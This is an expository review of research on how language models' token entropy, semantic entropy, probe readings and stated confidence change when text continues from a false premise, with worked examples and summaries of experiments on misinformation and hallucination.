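# Does a language model's internal uncertainty build up as it continues from a false premise?

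## What the question means and how it could be answered

A large language model is a program that continues text. Suppose that one copy of a model receives the beginning "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. A visitor who leaves the tower and walks along the river soon reaches", and that a second copy receives the same words with "Rome" in place of "Paris". The first will probably mention the Seine and its bridges. The second may mention the Tiber, return to the Seine, or stop to point out that the tower is in France. The second beginning contains a false premise, a false statement that the following text takes for granted. The question is how the model's uncertainty changes as it continues from that premise. The uncertainty might rise with each further sentence about the Roman tower, jump once at "Rome" and stay at that level, or fall again as the text establishes that the tower is in Rome.

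The answer matters somewhat in practice because models increasingly work from their own earlier output. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, describe coding agents in which a wrong diagnosis at the first step constrains every later correction, while the text stays as fluent as before. A monitor could detect such an error later in the text if uncertainty built up, but would have to catch it within a sentence or two if uncertainty faded.

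### What a model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each position, the model uses the prefix (all the text before that position) to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, write this probability as p(v_t | v_<t, θ), where v_t is the next token, v_<t is the prefix and θ stands for the model's parameters. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the prefix, and the computation repeats. The text generated this way is the continuation. Experimenters can also supply their own continuation and record the probabilities the model computes at each position.

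A language model computes the probabilities from the prefix through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Goel and colleagues examined, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these vectors, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on held-out ones.

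### Five signals that people call uncertainty

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If four tokens share the probability equally, H is 2 bits. If one token has 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, H is 1.36 bits, and if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.24 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which make the same values about 30% smaller.)

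Negative log-likelihood, also called surprisal, is −log₂ p for the token that actually came next. In the example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, surprisal is 0.51 bits if the likely token comes and 3.32 bits if one of the others does. Entropy is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, so it depends only on the prediction, while surprisal also depends on which token came. The two diverge where a false premise enters the text. After "The Eiffel Tower stands in", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "Rome" 0.001. Entropy is then low, but if "Rome" comes next, its surprisal is about 10 bits. That high value shows that the text contradicted one confident prediction, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the model is in the sentences that follow.

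Semantic entropy measures how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compute it by sampling several answers to one question, grouping those that entail each other, and taking the entropy over the groups. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" fall into one group. If eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, using each group's share of the answers as its probability gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If all ten mean Paris, the entropy is zero, however much the wording varies.

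A probe estimates correctness from a model's hidden states, and it can do so before the model has produced any answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Ouro, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Among responses that had stated no answer in their first 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A separate classifier that read only the visible text reached 0.770, so a probe that works may not have found anything that the text lacks. Researchers can also train probes on other targets, such as semantic entropy in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024).

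Stated confidence is the level of confidence that a model writes in its own output. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to add this level to its answers to arithmetic questions. When asked for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4, the model wrote "3" and then a confidence of "Medium". The stated level is generated text, so its tokens can have very low entropy whether the level is high or low.

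### How one signal can be high while another is low

These signals often disagree, sometimes completely. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, to flip a coin. The model's token entropy was 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, and the model answered heads every time, even when the prompt asked for a fair coin. The low token entropy reflected only the model's consistent tendency to answer heads.

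Semantic entropy has the same kind of blind spot. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which models hallucinated, meaning they gave fluent but false or invented answers. On 39% to 99% of these questions, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers shared one meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. A score based on token probabilities helped with many of these cases, but it still rated 21% to 56% of them as less uncertain than the median sound answer.

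Goel and colleagues gave models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier intermediate result was either right or wrong. A probe on the models' hidden states told the two apart with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, while the best signal from the token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. Peak token entropy was exactly at chance in the instruction-tuned models for which they report it. When the models were asked for a confidence figure, their answers fell at the two ends of the scale, with similar error rates at both. However, the probe detects a corrupted context, not uncertainty, and it did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

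Language models tend to state high confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average confidence derived from token probabilities on the same items. The two kinds of confidence may draw on partly different information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that hidden states just before the answer in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, helped predict each kind even after accounting for the other. Findings about stated confidence, such as that it stays level after a false premise, are therefore weak evidence about the hidden states, and vice versa.

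### The next word and the claim

Most of these disagreements come from the difference between uncertainty about which word comes next and uncertainty about whether a claim is true. Lin and colleagues pointed out that when a claim has many paraphrases, a model may give each one a low probability, so it can assign low token probabilities to a claim that it would repeat in every sample. Conversely, a model that reproduces a popular misconception in its standard wording may have low entropy at every token.

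A model can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty even when it can state the correct one in response to a different prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used direct questions to find facts that a model could state consistently, then reworded the prompts until it got some of them wrong. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. In the Roman tower example, the model might likewise produce confident sentences about the Tiber and still answer "Paris" if a user asked where the tower really stands.

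Researchers can measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately along one text. Grünefeld and colleagues compute both at each token, once for the next token and once for the answer that the model will eventually give. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) does much the same by sentence. It averages token entropy over the tokens of each sentence, and then measures how improbable a fixed answer is given the text so far:

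NLL_ans(P_t) = −(1/L) Σ log p(a_i | P_t, a_<i)

Here P_t is the prefix up to and including sentence t, and a_1 to a_L are the tokens of the answer. For the tower, this would mean pausing after every sentence, asking which city the tower is in, and recording the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome". The resulting curve could fall while the entropy of the running text rose, so a claim that "uncertainty accumulates" needs to specify which curve it is about.

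### Three places a false premise can come from

A user can embed the false premise in a question, such as "Which river flows past the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" Any direct answer accepts that the tower is in Rome, even though the user never states it. The model must begin either by correcting the user or by answering as if the premise were true, and some of the uncertainty in its first few tokens will reflect that choice.

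An experimenter can put the premise in the context, as a sentence in a document or an earlier line of a story. This gives the cleanest comparison, because the true and false versions can differ by only one word. But it can also make continuing from the false premise legitimate, since stories and hypothetical cases often contain false statements.

The model can also write the falsehood itself. Its first wrong output may then lead it into ever more elaborate false explanations, an effect for which Simhi and colleagues mention the name "snowballing". This origin matters most in practice and is the hardest to study. Models tend to make mistakes on questions that are difficult for them, so high uncertainty after a self-made error may come from the difficulty of the question rather than from the error. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the wrong value themselves and inserting it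 in place of the model's own earlier reply. This is a good control, but the model did not choose the inserted error and might never have chosen it.

### Accumulation, constant offset, absorption and no signal

Let U_false(t) be some chosen signal of uncertainty at sentence t after the false premise, and U_true(t) the same signal after the matched true one. What matters is the gap between them,

G(t) = U_false(t) − U_true(t),

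and its slope, the amount by which it changes from one sentence to the next. Accumulation is a gap that widens as the text goes on. A constant offset is a gap that appears at the false premise and then stays the same, and absorption is a gap that shrinks as the model treats the premise as settled. If the gap stays near zero throughout, there is no signal. These invented values of mean token entropy, in bits, show each pattern over five sentences:

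| Continuation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Slope of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True premise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |
| False, accumulation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| False, constant offset | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| False, absorption | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| False, no signal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

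Accumulation, constant offset and absorption all give an average entropy of 0.7 bits. An experimenter who compares only averages will find that the false premise raised entropy by 0.3 bits, but cannot tell which of the three occurred. Many published comparisons use only averages.

The true-premise control is necessary because uncertainty also changes for reasons unrelated to truth. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measures token entropy on real text as the model is given more of the preceding text. Entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token on books, and by slightly more on scientific documents, as the context grew from sixteen tokens to about a hundred kilobytes. The false-premise curve can therefore mislead when read alone. If entropy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after the false premise and from 0.8 to 0.3 after the true one, the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.4, which counts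 as accumulation even though both curves fall.

There is some evidence from ordinary problem-solving that tracking a model's uncertainty at each step reveals information that a single summary number loses. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty about its final answer as it worked through 300 school mathematics problems. The model got 68.8% of answers right when its uncertainty fell at every step, and 46.8% otherwise. The total size of the fall barely predicted whether an answer was right. The study did not involve false premises, so it supports tracking uncertainty step by step but does not show whether uncertainty builds up after a false premise.

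The two continuations are hard to match. If the model writes freely, the texts soon differ, and the fourth sentence of one may list bridges while the fourth sentence of the other gives a date. Bridges and dates differ in entropy whether or not the premise is true. The experimenter can instead write one continuation that fits both beginnings and feed it to the model twice, but the premise may have very little effect on a text bland enough to suit both Paris and Rome. A study that uses a probe should also hold the probe fixed, because otherwise a change in the reading could come from the probe. *Not One Belief* (2026) does this by fitting a probe on the first turn of a conversation and applying it unchanged to later turns. The direct test would apply a fixed probe for uncertainty to each token in many matched pairs. No published experiment appears to have done this, and most of the available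 evidence comes from designs that include some of these elements.

### Why a running total proves nothing

A rising total of surprisal doesn't show that uncertainty is building up. Surprisal is never negative, so its sum can only grow or stay level as the text gets longer, whether the text is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues divide the negative log-probability of a whole sequence by its number of tokens because it grows linearly with length. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, likewise average token entropy within each reasoning step. Both calculations yield a rate, which can rise, fall or stay level and is needed to tell whether the model is more uncertain in the tenth sentence than in the second.

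Probabilities of success compound in the same way. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty steps it is about 36%. A longer text is therefore less likely to be right throughout, which matters to a reader who needs every step to be right. But the last step is as reliable as the first, and a model with 95% confidence at every step would have accumulated no uncertainty in the sense defined above.

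The running total is misleading even after subtracting a true-premise control. In the five-sentence example, a constant offset gives summed gaps of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, which look just like accumulation. Absorption gives 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, so the total still rises at every sentence even though the uncertainty caused by the false premise is shrinking.

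## Why a false statement should change a model's certainty

Pretraining adjusts a language model only to predict the next token. A false statement should therefore change the model's certainty only if it carries information about the text that follows. Whether it does depends on how falsehoods are distributed across the model's training documents. Under different assumptions about this distribution, the change in certainty would accumulate, stay constant or be absorbed as the text continues.

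### Falsehoods that come in clusters

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument. Under its truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far has been true can therefore predict the rest better, even though its training data isn't labelled as true or false.

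Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that models trained on coherent documents learn to infer a hidden property of the whole document and use it to predict the next token. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that one such property is whether the writer belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, would answer a question truthfully, based on its hidden states at the end of the question. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 65%, which was better than guessing but far from reliable.

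Ravfogel and colleagues checked their hypothesis on MAVEN-FACT, a set of documents in which every event has a factuality label. They kept 71,274 event mentions with definite labels from 2,913 documents, and 2.09% of these labels were negative. If negative labels were distributed at random, two mentions from the same document would both be negative with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

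This is weaker support than it looks. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, told their annotators to judge each event from the text alone. A negative label therefore marks something the document reports as not having happened, such as an attack that never took place, and an accurate article can contain several of these. (Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but they are Wikipedia pages, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*.) The check shows that reports of events that didn't happen cluster within documents, which tells us little about whether errors do. Even if the labels did mark errors, the effect would be small, since after one negative mention, the chance that another from the same document is negative would be about 4% instead of 2%. The hypothesis is still plausible because some websites are clearly less reliable than others,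 but the size of the effect in real training data is unknown.

### Four tokens and one hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language to work out what a model would gain from tracking truth. Every text in it has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, written g(x). With probability ρ the text is true, meaning both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both attributes at random from the full list of attributes.

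One hidden bit, T, decides whether the whole text is true. A model that ignores T has to hedge whenever it predicts y′. A model that infers T from the first attribute can be confident in true texts and spread its probability evenly in false ones. When the list of attributes is very long, the average surprisal that this saves on y′ is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands on "true" with probability ρ. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. It is 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, because a model that almost never meets a false text gains little from recognising one.

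Take ρ = 0.8 and 512 attributes, and consider an ideal predictor that has memorised every correct attribute and applies Bayes' rule. Before it has seen any attribute, its entropy over the next one is 2.52 bits. If the first attribute turns out to be correct, the probability that the text is true rises from 0.8 to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/512) ≈ 0.9995,

because a random pick hits the correct attribute only once in 512 times. The entropy for y′ is then about 0.01 bits. If the first attribute is wrong, the text must be false, since true texts in this language contain no errors. All 512 attributes are now equally likely, and the entropy is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

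Suppose the text continues with more subjects and attributes under the same hidden bit. A second wrong attribute can't raise the entropy, which is already at 9 bits, the maximum for 512 options. The predictor already assigns probability 1 to the text being false. The uncertainty therefore rises once, at the first falsehood, and then stays higher by a constant offset.

### How normalisation flattens the prediction

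The ideal predictor shows what is worth learning, but not how a network could compute it. In the one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the answer lies in the lengths of vectors. When the network is about to predict y′, it adds up contributions from the earlier tokens. For a subject x, it has learned to add the expected attribute g(x) and subtract x. For an attribute y, it has learned to add the subject that y belongs to, written g⁻¹(y), and subtract y. Together x and y contribute

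ζ(x, y) = −α₁e_x + α₂e_{g⁻¹(y)} + β₁u_{g(x)} − β₂u_y,

where the e vectors stand for input tokens, the u vectors stand for possible outputs, and the α and β values are positive strengths. If y is the correct attribute, the terms cancel in pairs and little or nothing is left. If y is wrong, all four terms survive and make the total vector longer.

The network then normalises the total vector by dividing it by its length. If we set every strength to 1 and leave out the learned terms for token position, the total after a correct first attribute has length 1.25, the score for g(x′) is 0.27 and every other score is zero. After a wrong first attribute, the length is 1.41 and the score for g(x′) falls to 0.24. The score for g(x), which would have been the right answer for the previous subject, is now also 0.24.

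Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, in general, the correct attribute has a positive margin over every other attribute after a true start, but no lead after a false one. Even then, the network is less uncertain than the ideal predictor, which spreads probability evenly, because the network gives g(x) and g(x′) somewhat more probability than the rest.

This behaviour emerged in two phases of training. With ρ = 0.99 and 512 attributes, a small transformer memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. A linear probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the transformer began to assign a lower probability to the correct attribute after a false start. So a model can memorise facts long before false context affects its confidence in them.

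### Tests in models trained on ordinary language

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the training with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, and found the same two phases and the same rise in entropy on false sequences. But they built the correlation into the data by pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false, so models pretrained on ordinary text are a fairer test.

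One model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, completed sentences about which language a person speaks, after similar sentences that were either true or false. The correct answer was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers then shifted the model's hidden states at layer 11 along the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. This tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even in false context, so the encoding of truth seems to somewhat influence the prediction.

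However, a less probable correct answer doesn't always mean more uncertainty, because the lost probability may have gone to a single wrong language. The false sentences also concerned the same relation as the test sentence, so they may have set up a narrow pattern in which people speak the wrong languages, without lowering the model's confidence about anything else.

The other test measured entropy itself. Ravfogel and colleagues used copies of Pythia-6.9B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, saved at many points in training. They gave these copies sequences of four factual statements and measured the entropy at the last word, after context that was either all false or all true.

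| Training step | Entropy gap, false minus true context | Correct completions | AUROC of a probe for true or false context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.219 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 0.355 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 0.419 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 130,000 | 0.565 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 0.518 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The gap appeared once the model had begun to learn facts. It was still widening after step 80,000, when the share of correct completions had nearly levelled off. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can spread its predictions more widely after false text than after true text.

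The rows are stages of training, not positions in a text, so they are not evidence of accumulation. All the sequences had the same length, so the final gap may have appeared in full after one false statement or grown with each one. To find out which, an experiment has to vary the number of false statements, as experiments with runs of false equations do. In Pythia, the truth signal emerged gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates it. Theorem 1 therefore describes one way a network can create such a signal, and large models may well do it differently.

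### Sources that are only sometimes wrong

The single step in the artificial language depends on true texts containing no errors, so one mistake is enough to show that a text is not one of them. But real encyclopaedias contain mistakes, and conspiracy theorists get plenty of ordinary facts right.

In a softer case, with numbers invented for illustration, a text comes either from a reliable source, which errs in 2% of its statements, or from an unreliable one, which errs in 50%. The predictor starts 90% sure that the source is reliable, so the odds that it is unreliable are 1 to 9. The unreliable source is 25 times as likely to make a false statement, so each false statement multiplies these odds by 25. Each true statement roughly halves them.

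| Statements so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the next is false, if all so far were false | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the next is false, if all so far were true | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Here nearly all of the rise in uncertainty comes from the first two false statements. Uncertainty would rise more gradually if each false statement were weaker evidence about the source. If the reliable source erred in 20% of its statements, a false statement would multiply the odds that the source is unreliable by only 2.5. The chance that the next statement is false would then start at 0.23 and climb through 0.27, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44 to 0.47 after five false statements.

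The outcome is different if only true statements follow the false premise. With the original numbers, the chance of another falsehood is 0.37 just after the premise, then falls to 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06 with each of five true statements, because the evidence that the text is accurate increasingly outweighs the one mistake. This shrinking of the gap is absorption. It is impossible in the artificial language, where one error proves that the text is false.

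Some experiments suggest that real models weigh evidence in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. As the number of answers grew, the probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Bayesian updating produces this S-shaped curve because each example adds to the logarithm of the odds. A Bayesian model fitted to the data predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

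In that fit, though, the total evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas an ideal predictor would give each example its full weight. A rise that takes two statements in theory might therefore take many more in a real model. The personas also concerned attitudes rather than factual accuracy, so the result supports the shape of the curve but provides little evidence of how strongly a model reacts to a falsehood.

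Uncertainty doesn't always grow with the chance of falsehood, either. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic done by invented agents. Truthful agents used the correct meaning of an operator at least 80% of the time, untruthful ones at most 20% of the time, and each operator had exactly one wrong meaning. Suppose the agent's name is hidden, and truthful agents are wrong 10% of the time and untruthful ones 90%. The predictor again starts by assigning a 90% probability to the agent being truthful. After zero, one, two and three wrong answers, the chance that the next is wrong is 0.18, 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89. With only two possible answers, the entropy is 0.68, 1.00, 0.68 and 0.50 bits. The predictor ends up more certain than it began because it now assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

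### When the falsehood becomes predictable

The 9 bits in the artificial language likewise depend on false attributes being random. If every subject had one standard false attribute, the entropy after a false start would be zero. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods aren't spread evenly over possibilities.

There is some evidence that random and consistent errors affect training differently. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected if it had simply matched the frequencies in the training data. When the errors followed one systematic false rule, the correct share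 was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size up to 86 million parameters, so these models showed no preference for the truth. This is a single-author preprint, and with a different false rule the correct solution was slightly ahead, at 55.6%. Still, a false system seems to be about as easy to learn as a true one if it is consistent enough.

When a text elaborates on a false premise, the arithmetic is the same as for the unreliable source, but uncertainty goes down because the added details show whether the text is keeping to the premise. Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" the model gives equal probability to two continuations, one set in Rome, where the river is the Tiber, and one that drifts back to Paris and the Seine. Its entropy about the river is 1 bit. If the text then mentions the Colosseum, and that mention is 20 times as likely in the Roman version, the odds become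 20 to 1 in favor of Rome and the entropy falls to 0.28 bits. Another sentence of this kind lowers it to 0.03 bits.

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, measured something close to this in six Dutch language models. One of their 60 stories was about a peanut that sings and dances and is crazy about a girl. Without the stories, all six models had lower surprisal at the last word of sentences like "the peanut was salted" than of ones like "the peanut was in love". After the full stories, the pattern reversed in two GPT-2 models, and the other four showed no significant difference.

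So a few sentences can cancel an expectation that seemed fixed. But the stories are obviously fiction, and words such as "singing" and "crazy about her" may favour "in love" without any wider change in how the model treats the peanut. The comparison also covers only no story and the whole story, so it doesn't show how fast the expectation changed.

Copying also lowers token entropy. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reported that the probability of repeated tokens increases almost monotonically with each repetition, and illustrated this with the word "located" in sentences the model had generated. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that one repeated token in the context is enough to start the effect. Token entropy should therefore fall with each mention of the tower in Rome, whether or not the model represents the claim as true.

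The strength of this effect probably varies from model to model. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that smaller models fall back on repetition more often. The strength can also vary within one training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was 8. A model that merely continued the pattern would say 4. OLMo3-32B, an open model, scored 81% on such tests after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. If copying contributes much to absorption, two nearly identical versions of a model could absorb a false premise to very different degrees.

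### New claims and elaborations

The argument for absorption applies to sentences that elaborate the premise, and the one for accumulation to sentences that make new claims. "The Tiber flows past the tower" elaborates the premise. It is false in reality but almost certain if the tower is in Rome. "Rome is the capital of Spain" is a new claim that the premise doesn't imply, so its probability depends on how unreliable the text seems. "The tower opened in 1889" is also a new claim, but it is true and should restore some of the model's confidence in the source.

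Hidden states show a similar division. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. They tracked a direction in the hidden states that separates factual from non-factual answers. The two kinds of answer swapped positions along this direction for questions about the conversation's topic, but stayed roughly in place for general science questions. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

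This direction measures factuality, not uncertainty, so the finding doesn't show that entropy fell. But the finding fits poorly with the idea of one truth bit for a whole text, because we would then expect a conversation full of falsehoods to affect unrelated facts too.

The predicted gap between false-premise and true-premise continuations therefore depends on what comes after the premise:

| What follows the false premise | Predicted gap in uncertainty |
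| --- | --- |
| Elaborations of the premise | Jumps at the premise, then shrinks |
| New false claims with no pattern, where reliable texts never err | Jumps once, then stays level |
| New false claims with no pattern, where reliable texts sometimes err | Grows over the first few claims, then levels off |
| New false claims that follow a consistent rule | May grow at first, then shrinks as the rule becomes clear |
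| New true claims | Jumps at the premise, then shrinks, if reliable texts sometimes err |

A model that writes freely about the Roman tower will probably produce mostly elaborations, so its average token entropy should fall back towards that of the Paris version. If an experimenter instead added a new, unrelated falsehood after each sentence and then asked about some other fact, the model's uncertainty about that fact could rise over the first few rounds, even while the story's entropy fell.

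## Output uncertainty after true and false context

In most experiments on false context, researchers put a true or false statement before a short question and measure how certain the model is of its brief answer. This compares uncertainty after true and false context at only one position in the text, so it can't show how the gap changes as the model continues writing. A study that varies how often the falsehood appears comes somewhat closer to showing this.

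### One false statement and ten copies of it

In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) gave 1,000 trivia questions to four chat models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B, and Llama-2-13B. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and put a false statement before each one. For example, a question about who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* followed the claim that Alfred Hitchcock did. A comparison condition used a statement unrelated to the question, but no condition used a relevant true statement. The researchers computed entropy over the ten most probable tokens at each position and averaged it over the answer.

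In the reported experiments, uncertainty rose by as much as 56.6% when false information led a model to a wrong answer. When the models still answered correctly, their certainty barely changed. The average probability of the answer tokens differed by at most 0.02 between the clean, false and unrelated conditions in every model.

The size of the rise depends on which answers one compares. Even without an added statement, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones. Wrong answers had lower entropy after a false statement than without an added statement, and Fastowski and Kasneci suggest that this is because they mostly repeat the false statement. For GPT-4o, this comparison relies on a small baseline, since the model missed only about ten of its 790 questions without an added statement. Unrelated statements produced the highest uncertainty, perhaps because they contained no answer to repeat.

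The researchers then repeated the same false statement up to ten times before the question. Accuracy fell in every model:

| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| Unrelated statement | 95.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 73.4% |
| False statement, once | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| False statement, twice | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
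| False statement, five times | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| False statement, ten times | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

As the number of copies increased, all four models became steadily more certain of their wrong answers, while their uncertainty about correct answers levelled off. Fastowski and Kasneci report that uncertainty about wrong answers fell by up to 52.8% relative to answers to clean prompts. The initial rise of 56.6% is a maximum over several settings, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much of the rise disappeared.

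Entropy can rise and then fall in this way for the same reason as with the untruthful arithmetic agents. One false statement may make Kubrick and Hitchcock about equally likely, and further copies of that statement then make Hitchcock much more likely than Kubrick.

This is the best evidence from question answering for absorption, but it is limited. The experiment had no condition that repeated a true statement ten times. Copying makes repeated words more probable whether or not they are true, so repeating a true statement might have lowered entropy just as much, in which case the gap would not have shrunk. The set of wrong answers also changed as copies were added. GPT-4o was wrong on 7.9% of its questions after one false statement and on 31.3% after ten, so the averages cover different questions. Ten copies of one sentence are also a poor model of a continuation, which would normally add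 new details.

### Uncertainty among answers to false-premise questions

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, took facts that Llama-2-chat could state when asked directly, changed one element of each, and wrote questions that assumed the altered fact was true. For example, one question assumes that Albert Einstein won his Nobel Prize in 1920 rather than 1921. The 13-billion-parameter version could state every underlying fact in a set of 4,004 questions about films, but it answered only 24.3% of the false-premise versions correctly.

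The researchers tested whether uncertainty could separate hallucinated answers from sound ones. They compared three scores: the average surprisal of the answer, that average taken over several sampled answers, and a score that grouped the samples by meaning. The third reached an AUROC above 0.9 for the larger model and did far better than the other two. In this test, answers that accepted the false premise tended to be more uncertain than answers that resisted it.

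That result is weaker than the AUROC implies. The third score puts all correct samples into one group and gives each incorrect sample its own group, so computing it requires knowing which samples are correct. The number of wrong samples enters the formula directly, which makes wrong answers much easier to predict. The test also included no true-premise questions, so it shows that uncertainty varies among answers to false-premise questions, but not that the false premises raised it.

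In *DecoPrompt*, Xu and Ma (2024) measured the average surprisal of a prompt's tokens, which they call the prompt's entropy, before the model had written anything. Across 1,000 prompts that credited a book to the wrong celebrity, prompts with higher surprisal led to more hallucinated answers in every model they tested.

Wording alone seemed to affect whether the model hallucinated. In one example, a prompt described a fictitious man as holding "the distinctive identity" of the inventor of an imaginary boot. It scored 0.682, and Llama-2-13B-chat invented a biography for him. A paraphrase that called him "known far and wide" for the invention scored 0.673, and the model replied that there was no record of him. Xu and Ma's method, DecoPrompt, generates several paraphrases of a prompt and gives the model the one with the lowest score. They report that this reduced hallucination on both of their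 datasets. Since the paraphrases keep the false claim, a prompt's surprisal must partly measure how familiar its phrasing is.

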